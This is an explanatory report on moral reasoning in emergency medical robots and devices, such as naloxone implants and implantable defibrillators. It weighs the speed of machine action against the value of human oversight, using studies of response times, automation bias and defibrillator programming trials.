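# Moral and social reasoning in robots that make life-and-death decisions, and the role of human oversight

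## What would it mean for a robot to reason morally in an emergency?

Machine ethics, a field shared by computer science and philosophy, studies how to build machines whose behaviour towards people is morally acceptable. Medicine supplies some of its hardest cases, because some emergencies are over before a machine can consult a doctor, a nurse or even the patient. For example, a person recovering from opioid addiction may relapse at home, alone. The drug slows breathing, and oxygen in the blood falls. The antidote, naloxone, works only within a short window, and Imtiaz, Bandoian and Santoro (2021), in *Hypoxia driven opioid targeted automated device for overdose rescue*, point out that a patient who loses consciousness cannot take it. Ciatti, Vázquez-Guardado and colleagues (2024), in *An autonomous implantable device for the prevention of death from opioid overdose*, describe an implant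 that can release the drug itself, which they have tested only in animals. An optical sensor under the skin tracks oxygen in the tissue. When signs of an overdose persist for 30 seconds, a warning appears on the patient's phone. If the patient does not respond within ten seconds, the implant releases naloxone and the phone alerts first responders.

The overdose implant gives that dose without anyone's approval, following a timer and a set of thresholds. Those rules may be enough for an overdose, but other emergencies involve a patient who refuses help, or two patients and only one rescuer. Can designers give a machine the moral and social judgement to handle these cases, and should they let it act on that judgement?

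### Where the human stands

In robotics, autonomy means the capacity to decide what to do without a person's instruction. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, uses the word for machines that have this capacity to varying degrees. In medical ethics, autonomy means a patient's right to decide about their own treatment, and a robot that makes more decisions on its own can reduce the patient's autonomy in this sense.

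A time-critical decision, such as whether to give naloxone for an overdose, loses much or all of its value if it is delayed by seconds or minutes. Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency and chance of benefit when care is scarce, often requires many such decisions in a row. It is also harder than treating a single overdose because helping one patient first means making another wait.

Engineers describe the human's role in relation to the machine's loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop (some writers say "off the loop"), no person can approve or stop the action in time.

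A human can go from being on the loop to being out of it within seconds, even though the device and its software stay the same. During the implant's ten-second warning, a conscious patient is on the loop and can abort the rescue. If the patient has already passed out and is alone, the implant runs with the human out of the loop. It sends the emergency alert as it releases the drug, so whoever receives the alert is too late to object.

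### Values settled in advance and values weighed on the spot

The implant contains moral choices even though it does no moral reasoning. When the patient is asleep, it waits 60 seconds before the warning instead of 30, because sleep apnoea also lowers oxygen and could set off a false alarm. Its designers accepted an extra 30 seconds of a real overdose in return for fewer false alarms. They also made silence count as consent to the dose, which treats a needless dose as a smaller mistake than a missed overdose. These are design-time value choices, moral trade-offs that people settle in advance through a rule, a threshold or a default. Such choices don't require software. SciTechDaily's *This Tiny Wearable Patch Could Automatically Reverse a Fentanyl Overdose* describes a skin patch in which fentanyl itself opens molecular gates that hold back the naloxone.

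In run-time moral reasoning, the machine itself weighs duties, harms or values when the situation arises. Tatjana Kochetkova gives an example in the opening chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's *Machine Medical Ethics* (2015). Susan and Michael Anderson programmed a robot to bring patients their tablets and to tell the doctor if a patient did not take them. Kochetkova imagines a more flexible version, facing a patient who snaps at it for interrupting a favourite television programme. If skipping the dose would do little damage, a second reminder may not be worth the displeasure it causes. If the illness is dangerous, the robot should insist and perhaps notify the doctor. The right response depends on facts that are known together only at the bedside, so the robot has to weigh them there.

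The argument for run-time moral reasoning starts from the fact that designers cannot foresee every situation a robot will face. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, observe that as machines enter more changeable and uncertain settings, designers find it harder to work out in advance the ethics of every action a machine might take. Scheutz adds that precautions can do harm when circumstances change. He gives the example of a warehouse robot that stops abruptly because a worker has come close, so that the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it.

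Emergencies complicate this argument because they are often unforeseen, which favours reasoning on the spot, and short, which favours an answer worked out beforehand. Scheutz himself asks whether a robot could finish a moral calculation when an unexpected event requires immediate action, and notes that strategies can be computed in advance only in limited domains. A robot that reasons at run time also still depends on its makers' values, since somebody chose which duties the reminder robot weighs and how much each one counts. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, reports the objection that any programmed hierarchy of rules reflects its designers' beliefs and may hide their biases.

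### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In 2006, the philosopher James Moor published a classification of ethical machines that the field still uses. It sorts machines by the role ethics plays in what they do. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) explains the classification for general readers.

An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner arrive on time. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a fitness tracker, which may improve its wearer's health. A clinical thermometer is another example, since its reading can help or harm a patient even though it only measures temperature.

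Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into their design. Examples include a cockpit alarm that warns a pilot when the plane is too close to the ground and a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out. Moor describes these as designed reflexes. The overdose implant fits this description well because, if it works, it protects life reliably without representing life as worth protecting.

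An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. For Moor, such a machine acts from ethics and not merely in accordance with it. Kochetkova's flexible reminder robot would be an explicit agent because it considers both the patient's benefit and refusal in its reasoning.

Full ethical agents also make ethical judgements, and they have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about something). Moor's example is a normal adult human. No medical device is a full ethical agent, and according to Dennis and Fisher, most experts think no existing computer system has full moral agency to any meaningful extent.

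*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2019 reply to sceptics of the field, describes a small step from impact agents to implicit ones, a much harder step to explicit ones, and a huge gap beyond those. Czyszczoń still places most current AI applications among the implicit agents, arguing that their moral behaviour consists of hard-coded safety constraints. That description fits implants and collision-avoidance systems better than it fits language models, which can produce moral arguments on request.

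Writers also disagree about where the implicit class ends. Dennis and Fisher classify a system as explicit if it considers right and wrong when making decisions. *Immune Moral Models?* (2021) adopts a stricter test, under which an explicit agent must know what is ethical and also have enough autonomy to choose something unethical. If engineers gave the reminder robot a fixed formula for weighing duties and proved that it always obeys the formula, the robot would be explicit on the first test but implicit on the second, and a hospital might find the second label more reassuring.

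Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) raise a deeper objection in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. They note that Moor never defines a moral agent and that one can doubt whether an autopilot is an agent at all. His classification is still usable as a description of how machines are designed, as long as readers don't take the word "agent" as a claim about what the machine is.

### What social reasoning adds

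Social reasoning means working out people's wishes, roles, relationships and expectations, and what these imply for action. Without getting this right, a robot could hold a sound principle, such as respect for a patient's refusal, and still apply it wrongly because it misread the patient.

Ciatti and colleagues envisage surgeons fitting the implant shortly before a patient leaves addiction treatment, so that every later rescue would rest on consent given while the patient was well. If someone then cancels the warning, it may be a patient who is fine, a patient already confused by the drug, or another person who has picked up the phone. The detection algorithm can't distinguish between these cases from oxygen and movement, whereas a nurse in the room would look at the patient and ask.

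A robot may also have difficulty interpreting distress and identifying who has authority. A patient who shouts at a robot may be refusing treatment, or may be frightened or in pain. A relative who says "stop" may have the legal power to decide for the patient, or may be too upset to watch. A care robot that needs a supervisor's approval but cannot reach the supervisor has to work out whether anyone else present can approve the action.

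People handle much of this by recognising the kind of situation they are in. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) lists the cues: the place, the time of day, people's roles and relationships, and what they are trying to do. Together, these cues activate a set of norms. Cutting off a stranger's shirt is assault in the street but ordinary practice in a trauma bay, so a robot that carries casualties from one to the other needs to recognise the change.

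### The components of moral competence

Malle and Scheutz, a psychologist and a computer scientist, treat moral competence as a set of separate abilities, two of which are prerequisites for the rest. A robot needs a system of norms, from concrete rules to broader principles to abstract values such as fairness, whose order of priority depends on the context. It also needs a moral vocabulary, with terms for norms, violations and responses such as blame or forgiveness, so that it can represent norms and talk about them.

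Moral judgement builds on these. At its simplest, it means detecting that an event violates a norm. Judging the person responsible also requires working out what that person caused, whether they meant to, and what they could have done differently.

Malle and Scheutz group emotion with judgement, but they find no compelling evidence that moral judgement requires it. They think emotion matters more in communicating a judgement to someone else. A robot that coldly remarks that a man deserves blame for hitting a child may upset the listener, who expects some sign of concern. Writing alone, Scheutz gives emotion a larger role in human decisions. He suggests that a carer's decision to break a rule to relieve a patient's pain probably depends partly on empathy. The two positions are compatible if a robot can reach the same decision by attending carefully to the patient's pain without sharing it.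 Malle and Scheutz think few people would then deny that the robot acted morally.

The robot must also be able to decide and act. It has to represent its goals and options, search for relevant information, weigh values and probabilities, and choose a course of action that it can revise if the facts change. A robot that detects norm violations may still be unable to do this. Young children notice many violations well before they can reliably apply norms in their own plans.

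The last component is communication. A robot that knowingly broke a norm should give people the reasons that justify the act, while one that broke a norm by accident should explain what caused it and what could have prevented it. When a decision is time-critical, most of this explanation has to wait until afterwards, so the robot must keep a record of why it acted.

A machine can have some of these abilities and lack others. This matters in emergencies because a triage robot might need excellent judgement about urgency but very little skill in criticising people. The framework lists what ordinary people expect of one another and is not meant to define true moral competence, so a robot could meet those expectations and still choose badly.

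### Three questions that need separate answers

People who argue about emergency robots often treat three questions as one: whether a machine can produce acceptable choices, whether it is a moral agent, and whether people should let it decide.

Evidence can at least partly settle the first question. Moor proposes to test a robot much as one would test a person, by comparing its decisions with those of good human decision-makers or by asking it to justify them. He prefers asking for justifications because people disagree about ethics. Passing would show competence only in the kind of decision tested. Moor compares the robot to a chess program, which plays well without consciousness because it receives the right information and processes it well. He recognises that the comparison is weak on common sense. Ethics constantly draws on everyday knowledge that computers have largely lacked, whereas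 chess is a closed world.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a machine a moral agent. One definition that Tolmeijer and colleagues quote requires free choice, deliberation about what one ought to do, and an understanding of moral rules. Other philosophers drop the mental requirements and count a machine as accountable if it is the source of a morally significant act. The choice of definition affects blame and rights more than the quality of the machine's decisions. Dennis and Fisher hold that explicit agents are not full moral agents, so the developer or deployer has to make sure that the agents' reasoning is ethical. Czyszczoń cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's warning that calling machines agents may shift blame away from their designers. This could create a responsibility gap, in which no person seems fairly answerable for a harm because a machine made the choice. Kochetkova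 also sees a practical reason to stop at explicit agents, because a full moral agent would have rights and hospitals would need its consent before putting it to work.

Whether a robot should be permitted to make a decision is a separate question from whether it can make it well. In Moor's example, a robot might be able to choose someone's next meal, but that person could still reasonably prefer to choose it. He thinks it may be right to let robots decide where humans are too biased or disorganised to do the job, and suggests that robots might one day distribute aid and perform triage after a disaster more fairly than people did after Hurricane Katrina. Others would attach conditions such as meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that its actions trace back to a person who understands it.

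Kochetkova would confine medical machines to cases on which medical experts agree and leave the rest to people. Giving naloxone for an overdose easily meets that condition, but much of triage may not. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that declining to act is also a moral choice, which raises a problem for the proposal in disputed cases. Handing such a case to a human works when one is available to respond, but if a robot is alone with two casualties and does nothing because experts disagree about whom to treat first, both go untreated.

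## When is a human too slow to intervene?

A person who intervenes in an emergency has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is and decide what to do. The decision must then reach the person or machine that will carry it out, and the action itself takes time. When a machine stops to ask for approval, each of these steps delays the patient's treatment.

### Where the time goes

In ventricular fibrillation, a form of cardiac arrest, the heart quivers instead of pumping, and an electric shock can restore its rhythm. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Pagnoni, Bolognesi and colleagues, 2026) reports that cell injury begins 60 to 90 seconds after the circulation stops, and that irreversible brain damage accelerates after about four minutes without resuscitation. It cites a study of Las Vegas casinos in which 74% of people survived when the first shock came within three minutes of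 collapse, compared with 49% when it came later.

*Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues, 2024) analysed 3,723 witnessed cardiac arrests in the Netherlands. Each extra minute between the emergency call and the first shock was associated with a 6% lower chance of leaving hospital alive. This is a smaller drop than the commonly cited figure of about 10% for every minute without intervention, which the review *Cardiac Arrest* repeats. One likely reason is that 84% of the Dutch patients received resuscitation before the ambulance crew arrived, which slows the damage.

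*Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (Hübler, Hensel and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly full surgical teams already in the operating theatre responded to a sudden cardiac arrest. Six teams each responded three times, with a surgical robot attached to a mannequin set-up. On average, they began detaching the robot 12.8 seconds after the monitor showed fibrillation, and detaching it took another 30.9 seconds. They started chest compressions at 45.6 seconds and delivered the shock at 88.8 seconds. Noticing, understanding and deciding therefore took about 13 of the 89 seconds, and physical work and coordination took most of the rest. A machine that only decided faster would have saved little time, but one that could also withdraw its own arms might have saved much more.

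Severe bleeding allows more time to intervene, at least when it is in the trunk. *Thoracic vascular injury remains the leading cause of death in traumatic haemorrhage* (Wannberg, Lindén and colleagues, 2026) examined 226 patients who died of bleeding at a Stockholm trauma centre. Help typically reached the scene 10 minutes after the alarm and the patient reached hospital at 43 minutes. The first emergency intervention came 47 minutes after that, so the medians add up to about 90 minutes. Patients with chest bleeding died at a median of 77 minutes, and those with abdominal bleeding at 127. The study left out people who died at the scene and everyone who survived, so it can't show how long bleeding patients in general have. Still, three minutes of a doctor's deliberation would matter less here than the journey and the wait for surgery.

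*Damage Control for Vascular Trauma from the Prehospital to the Operating Room* reports that a patient with a wounded limb may bleed to death within minutes without a tourniquet. It cites a military series of 309 injured limbs in which 90% of casualties survived if the tourniquet was applied before circulatory shock, and 10% if it was applied after. Casualties already in shock had probably lost more blood from worse wounds, so timing may not explain the whole gap. Responders took a median of six minutes to reach the 680 bleeding patients in *Epidemiology of Trauma-Related Hemorrhage and Time to Definitive Care Across North America*. That is too long for some limb wounds, even if responders decide what to do as soon as they arrive.

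Injuries during surgery are rarer. *Laparoscopic Major Vascular Injuries Report of Two Cases and Review* reports that a major vessel is damaged in 0.2% to 0.5% of keyhole operations, and that 6% to 13% of those patients die. The time available to intervene depends on which vessel is bleeding and whether somebody can press on it. In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console away from the patient, and the robot's arms are between them. Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues (2026), in *When seconds matter*, describe one hospital where repeated drills cut the time needed to remove the robot in an emergency from three minutes to 40 seconds.

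Communication between people uses up part of that time. In *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) asked a panel of 52 people who work with surgical robots how to detach the robot from a patient in an emergency. The panel wanted the surgeon to declare the emergency aloud and the team to acknowledge it. It also wanted bedside staff to wait for the console surgeon's instruction before removing instruments, even in the most urgent cases. An arm may be holding a bleeding vessel shut, and removing it too soon could be catastrophic. But the panel agreed unanimously that a suitably trained assistant may open the abdomen and pack the wound without waiting for the surgeon to reach the table.

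### No time, no connection, no attention

A human can be too slow in different ways. Sometimes the harm happens before a person can react. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to a simple visual signal, and in that time a surgical tool moving at 20 millimetres per second travels 5 millimetres. If an autonomous tool is about to cut an artery, a surgeon watching the screen is nominally on the loop but cannot react in time to stop it. The protection has to be in place before the movement starts, for example as a boundary that the tool cannot cross.

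In other cases, a capable person has time to intervene but lacks a reliable connection to the robot. Healthcare in Europe's *Humanoid robot team shows promise for surgery* reports an experiment in which surgeons in San Diego operated on pigs through remotely controlled humanoid robots. The team hopes to use such robots on battlefields and in search and rescue, but is still working on the delay between the surgeon's movements and the robot's over long distances. This delay slows every exchange between the human and the robot. If the connection fails completely, the human cannot intervene at all, so designers need a fallback action that the robot takes by default.

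A person may also be present and connected but not paying attention. A nurse two doors away could arrive within seconds, but may have learned to ignore the alarm. The hospital could respond by reducing false alarms or giving the nurse fewer patients, so a missed alarm does not prove that the machine needs more authority.

### Asking or acting: a small model

The cost of delay can be set against the cost of error in a simple model. Suppose the chance of rescue decays at rate k per minute, so that after t minutes a fraction exp(−kt) of it remains. A machine that acts at once chooses wrongly with probability m. A human reviewer chooses wrongly with probability h, but takes t minutes. Asking is better only when

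exp(−kt)(1 − h) > 1 − m

Suppose k = 0.1, which is close to the 10% rule for cardiac arrest, and the reviewer errs 2% of the time. A three-minute review leaves 74% of the original chance, and the reviewer's errors reduce that to about 73%. The review therefore helps only if the machine errs more than about 27% of the time. For a thirty-second review, the threshold is about 7%. The table also includes the slower decline that Stieglis and colleagues measured.

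| Length of review | Machine error rate above which asking pays, at k = 0.1 | The same, if survival falls 6% per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4% | 3% |
| 30 seconds | 7% | 5% |
| 1 minute | 11% | 8% |
| 3 minutes | 27% | 19% |
| 10 minutes | 64% | 47% |

For short reviews, the threshold is close to h + kt, so the machine's error rate must exceed the reviewer's by roughly the share of the chance lost during the wait. At k = 0.1, a machine that errs 5% of the time is worth checking only if the check takes less than about 19 seconds. The teams in the arrest simulation were all in the room and needed 13 seconds to notice and start responding.

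The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as an error. If a patient has refused resuscitation, a prompt and technically perfect shock may be wrong, and that wouldn't show up in survival figures. In such cases, human review may be worth the delay even when the machine's medical judgement is excellent. The model also treats all errors as equally bad, though a needless incision is much worse than a needless warning.

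The calculation also depends on the reviewer always replying. If the reviewer answers nine times in ten and the machine does nothing without an answer, the threshold for a thirty-second review rises from 7% to 16%. If the machine instead acts by itself after a minute of silence, the threshold drops back to about 8%. Much of the increase therefore comes from what the machine does when nobody answers, which designers can change.

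Finally, in the model, the reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's. But a reviewer who relies on the machine's recommendation will fail most often when the machine is wrong, which is the case the review is meant to catch.

### Alarms and the people who stop answering them

Nurses who respond to hospital monitors are already on the loop, so their response times are evidence of how quickly supervisors act in practice. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. Of the alarms about the patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ward called for no action. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, the nurse took a median of 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8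 minutes on the ward to come in or look through a window.

In one study, nurses took longer to respond to a patient's monitor the more often it had sounded useless alarms in the previous two hours. This fits alarm fatigue, in which repeated false or unimportant alarms make people less responsive. The study was too small to separate the effects of fatigue and workload, and the nurses knew they were on camera.

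Slow responses are sometimes the result of triage, however. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* describes a later study by the same group, in which nurses reached patients with lethal-arrhythmia alarms in about a minute on average, while about half of the less critical alarms went unanswered for more than ten minutes. The nurses were deciding for themselves which alarms were urgent, and doing some of it well. In the model with k = 0.1, asking a human who responds in one minute is justified if the machine errs more than 11% of the time. If the human takes ten minutes, the machine must err more than 64% of the time. A machine that asks about everything may cause people to take ten minutes to answer requests they would otherwise have answered in one.

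### Supervisors who agree with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

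These figures show how correlated errors affect the model. If a reviewer never overrules a correct machine but catches only 46% of its mistakes, then with k = 0.1 a thirty-second review is worthwhile only if the machine errs more than about 10% of the time, and a three-minute review only above about 43%. For a reviewer who catches 20% of mistakes, the thresholds are about 20% and 64%. The catch rates come from mammography and may not hold in emergencies, and a system that errs on 30% of cases after a perfect start would be unusual. Even so, correlated errors clearly raise the machine error rate above which review is worthwhile.

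Wrong advice has made other clinicians less accurate too. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, but incorrect support made the professionals less accurate than they were without AI. The review also warns that explanations don't reliably solve this problem and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

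Time pressure may make matters worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants read tissue samples with advice from an AI. They gave the advice more weight when they had to hurry, and its errors then seemed to do more damage. But AI assistance also reduced the overall drop in performance that hurrying caused, and automation bias was not the main bias in the experiment. So AI advice can help rushed clinicians on average while making the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

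### Are people and machines better together?

Human supervision might still be useful if people and machines made better decisions together than either did alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, combinations performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (Hedges' g = −0.23). Combining them improved on the better of the two when the human alone outperformed the AI, but made performance worse when the AI alone outperformed the human.

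In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to gather 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI clearly outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). A reviewer weaker than the machine may therefore reduce accuracy, even if the delay does no harm. The results vary widely, though, and average performance is a poor guide to how well a supervisor can prevent a rare disaster.

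Doctors can also neglect good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group. The doctors had minutes for each case, so haste does not explain why the model helped them so little.

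The effect of AI advice also depends on who receives it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions sharply reduced the gains. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 randomised simulation, came closer to live care by giving doctors AI support during spoken consultations, while they were still forming their hypotheses. It also reports a sign of overreliance.

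### Moral choices in four seconds

A diagnosis has a correct answer, but many emergency decisions also involve a conflict of values. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on such conflicts with 36 cadets and officers at a Belgian military academy. Participants played drone operators and had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. In the morally difficult trials, attacking could harm civilians and holding back could endanger allies.

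Participants attacked in 96% of the trials where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong, and 60% of the difficult ones. The researchers expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI and so change their decisions, but reported that neither time nor advice significantly affected attack rates. Advice could still have influenced individual decisions, because attack rates can stay level if it pushes some choices towards attacking and others away from it. The analysis did not measure how often participants followed the advice.

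Participants did feel less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, average ratings fell from 75 without AI to 69 with it, and from 73 to 71 when participants had less time. These shifts are small and come from a simulation, but they are awkward for anyone who adds a human to a fast decision to keep somebody responsible for it.

### Green's criticism, and when oversight works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what those policies ask of them. He also argued that requiring oversight makes a flawed algorithm look safe and lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability for it. He proposed that institutions justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting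 the algorithm.

Green wrote about government decisions, most of which allow far more time than a cardiac arrest. A hospital could still meet his demand for evidence by timing its staff and planting errors to see how many they catch. His pessimism about supervisors applies less fully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and other studies of that type found much weaker evidence of bias. The mammography result is a reason not to rely on expertise alone, but the pattern suggests that studies of people with no expertise or stake in the task may understate how well a practised clinician can supervise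 a machine.

How the work is divided also matters. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they caution that this is a correlation. An emergency robot might control bleeding by itself while a remote medic finds out whether the patient has refused a transfusion. The medic would provide information the robot lacks without delaying urgent treatment.

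Training and equipment can also shorten the human's response. In Hübler and colleagues' robotic-surgery simulations, the average time to chest compressions fell from 58 seconds in the first run to 32 in the third, which came unannounced three to five months later. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* reports that, in a simulated ward, a smartwatch that helped nurses sort alarms cut their median response to the important ones from 8.1 minutes to 3.3. That is a large improvement for a patient who is slowly getting worse, but in a cardiac arrest, under the model with k = 0.1, waiting for the nurse would still be better only if the machine erred more than about 29% of the time.

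## What do medical machines already decide on their own?

Cardiac arrest leaves so little time for treatment that doctors have long given some patients a machine that treats it without human approval, the implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD). A doctor places this battery-powered device under the skin of the chest, with one or more wires running into the heart. It monitors every beat and can deliver a shock within seconds of detecting a dangerous rhythm. Some patients receive one after surviving such a rhythm (secondary prevention), and others because their heart disease puts them at high risk of a first one (primary prevention). Doctors in Europe implanted more than 85,000 ICDs in 2013, according to *The incidence and impact of implantable cardioverter defibrillator shocks* (Stoevelaar, Brinkman-Stoppelenburg and colleagues, 2018).

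One way to judge how much a machine like this decides is to ask who chooses the goal, the action and the timing. With an ICD, the patient and doctor choose the goal when they agree to the implant. The manufacturer and the doctor decide which actions the device can take and under what conditions. The device then chooses an action and when to take it, without human involvement.

### How a defibrillator decides to shock

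The device first measures the time between heartbeats, using a wire in one of the heart's lower chambers, the ventricles, to detect each beat's electrical signal. The heart rate in beats per minute is 60,000 divided by the gap in milliseconds, so a threshold of 200 beats per minute corresponds to a gap of 300 milliseconds. Doctors divide fast heart rates into zones and set how long a rhythm in each zone must last before the device treats it.

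A fast heart rhythm isn't necessarily dangerous. The heart speeds up during exercise, and faults in the upper chambers can make the ventricles, the lower chambers, beat quickly without stopping the circulation. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles, is more threatening because it can turn into fibrillation. The device distinguishes these rhythms with tests called discriminators. One compares the timing of the upper and lower chambers, since ventricles that beat independently are probably the source of the fast rhythm. Another compares the shape of each beat's signal with a stored example of the patient's normal beat.

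If the device classifies the rhythm as ventricular, it may first deliver antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small electrical pulses that can interrupt a fast rhythm. If pacing fails, or if the rate is very high, the device charges and delivers a shock, which is painful for a patient who is awake. It then rechecks the rhythm and repeats the treatment if necessary.

The discriminators can fail together. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes a patient whose doctors had set the threshold at 370 milliseconds, about 162 beats per minute, because of an earlier ventricular tachycardia at that rate. The patient later developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers. The timing between the chambers kept changing, so the first test classified them as independent. Over eight beats, the signal's match to its reference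 shape averaged less than 70%. Both tests indicated a ventricular rhythm, so the device gave the patient a needless shock.

A device can also miss a cardiac arrest. Gerstenfeld's *Are Implanted Defibrillator Therapies Deactivated at End of Life?* discusses a Swedish study of 130 devices that pathologists removed after death. Three of the patients died because their device did not detect the electrical signals of ventricular fibrillation. Other devices have worked as designed but left a dangerous rhythm untreated because it was slower than the threshold.

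### What the threshold trades away

The choice of threshold can be written as a comparison of two errors. Suppose a fast rhythm has probability p of being deadly if nobody treats it. Missing a deadly rhythm costs M, and treating a harmless one costs N. Treatment is better when pM > (1 − p)N, or

p > N / (M + N)

If a missed arrest is 1,000 times as bad as a needless shock, the device should treat whenever the probability of an arrest is above about 0.1%. This favours a very sensitive device, and early programming followed the same logic. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, doctors believed that low thresholds and short detection times were necessary to prevent sudden death, even though these settings caused more needless shocks.

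The formula leaves out the option of waiting a few seconds and checking again. Some fast rhythms stop by themselves, so waiting spares those patients treatment but delays the shock for everyone else. If the chance of rescue falls by about 10% a minute, as in the model of human review above, a 12-second wait reduces that chance by about 2%.

The MADIT-RIT trial tested whether doctors had set the balance correctly by randomly assigning 1,500 primary-prevention patients to three ways of programming the device. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) summarises the settings and results. In the table, "needless treatment" means pacing or a shock for a rhythm that did not come from the ventricles.

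| | Conventional (514 patients) | High-rate (500) | Delayed (486) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 beats per minute | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Monitor only | Treat after 60 seconds |
| 200 beats per minute and above | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds, or 2.5 seconds from 250 beats |
| Patients with needless treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Patients treated for a ventricular rhythm | 22% | 9% | 6% |
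| Deaths | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Both new settings cut needless treatment by at least three-quarters. Fainting, a sign that dangerous rhythms were lasting too long, affected about 4.5% of patients in each of the three groups. Patients in the high-rate group died at less than half the rate of the conventional group (hazard ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85). The delayed setting appeared to reduce deaths slightly less, and its effect could be due to chance (0.56, 0.30 to 1.02).

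Most of the treatment that patients avoided was pacing. Needless shocks affected 4% of the conventional group, 2% of the high-rate group and 3% of the delayed group, and these differences could be due to chance. The lower death rate is therefore surprising, because doctors had worried mainly about shocks. The American College of Cardiology suggests that pacing may harm some patients, but calls the results hypothesis-generating. The death rates correspond to only about 34 deaths in the conventional group and 16 in the high-rate group. The trial also excluded people with chronic atrial fibrillation, a common cause of false detections.

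Cardiologists call treatment for genuine ventricular rhythms "appropriate", but more than half of it disappeared under the new settings without any visible harm to patients. The conventional devices had often identified the rhythm correctly but treated an episode that would have ended by itself, which a test of accuracy alone would have counted as a success.

MADIT-RIT therefore improved a value choice made at design time without giving the device any moral reasoning. But such a choice can stay in use after newer evidence has superseded it. When *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* appeared, far more patients had devices that doctors had programmed before the newer trials than received a first implant each year. The old settings stayed in place until somebody changed them.

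### Shocks to patients who are dying

An ICD can also do the wrong thing even when it identifies a deadly rhythm correctly and treats it promptly. Most patients with an ICD eventually die of something other than a sudden arrhythmia, often heart failure or cancer. As they approach death, their hearts may develop the rhythms that the device is designed to stop, and the device will treat them unless someone has turned off its shock function.

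Stoevelaar and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of shocks from implantable defibrillators in the last month of life. In two American studies from the 1990s, 24% and 33% of patients who died non-suddenly received at least one shock in their last 24 hours. In six later studies that did not separate sudden from gradual deaths, the share ranged from 3% to 32%. Many of these patients had older devices and a history of dangerous rhythms, so patients today may face a lower risk. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* cites a more recent Dutch study in which 9% of patients received shocks in their last month.

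The shocks can be terrible to witness. One relative in the review described a patient who received a shock every 20 minutes, woke as if from a bad dream and lost consciousness again. In a survey of hospices, administrators reported that 92% of family members who saw the shocks found them distressing. Evidence of what the patients felt is weaker because it comes from doctors and hospice staff.

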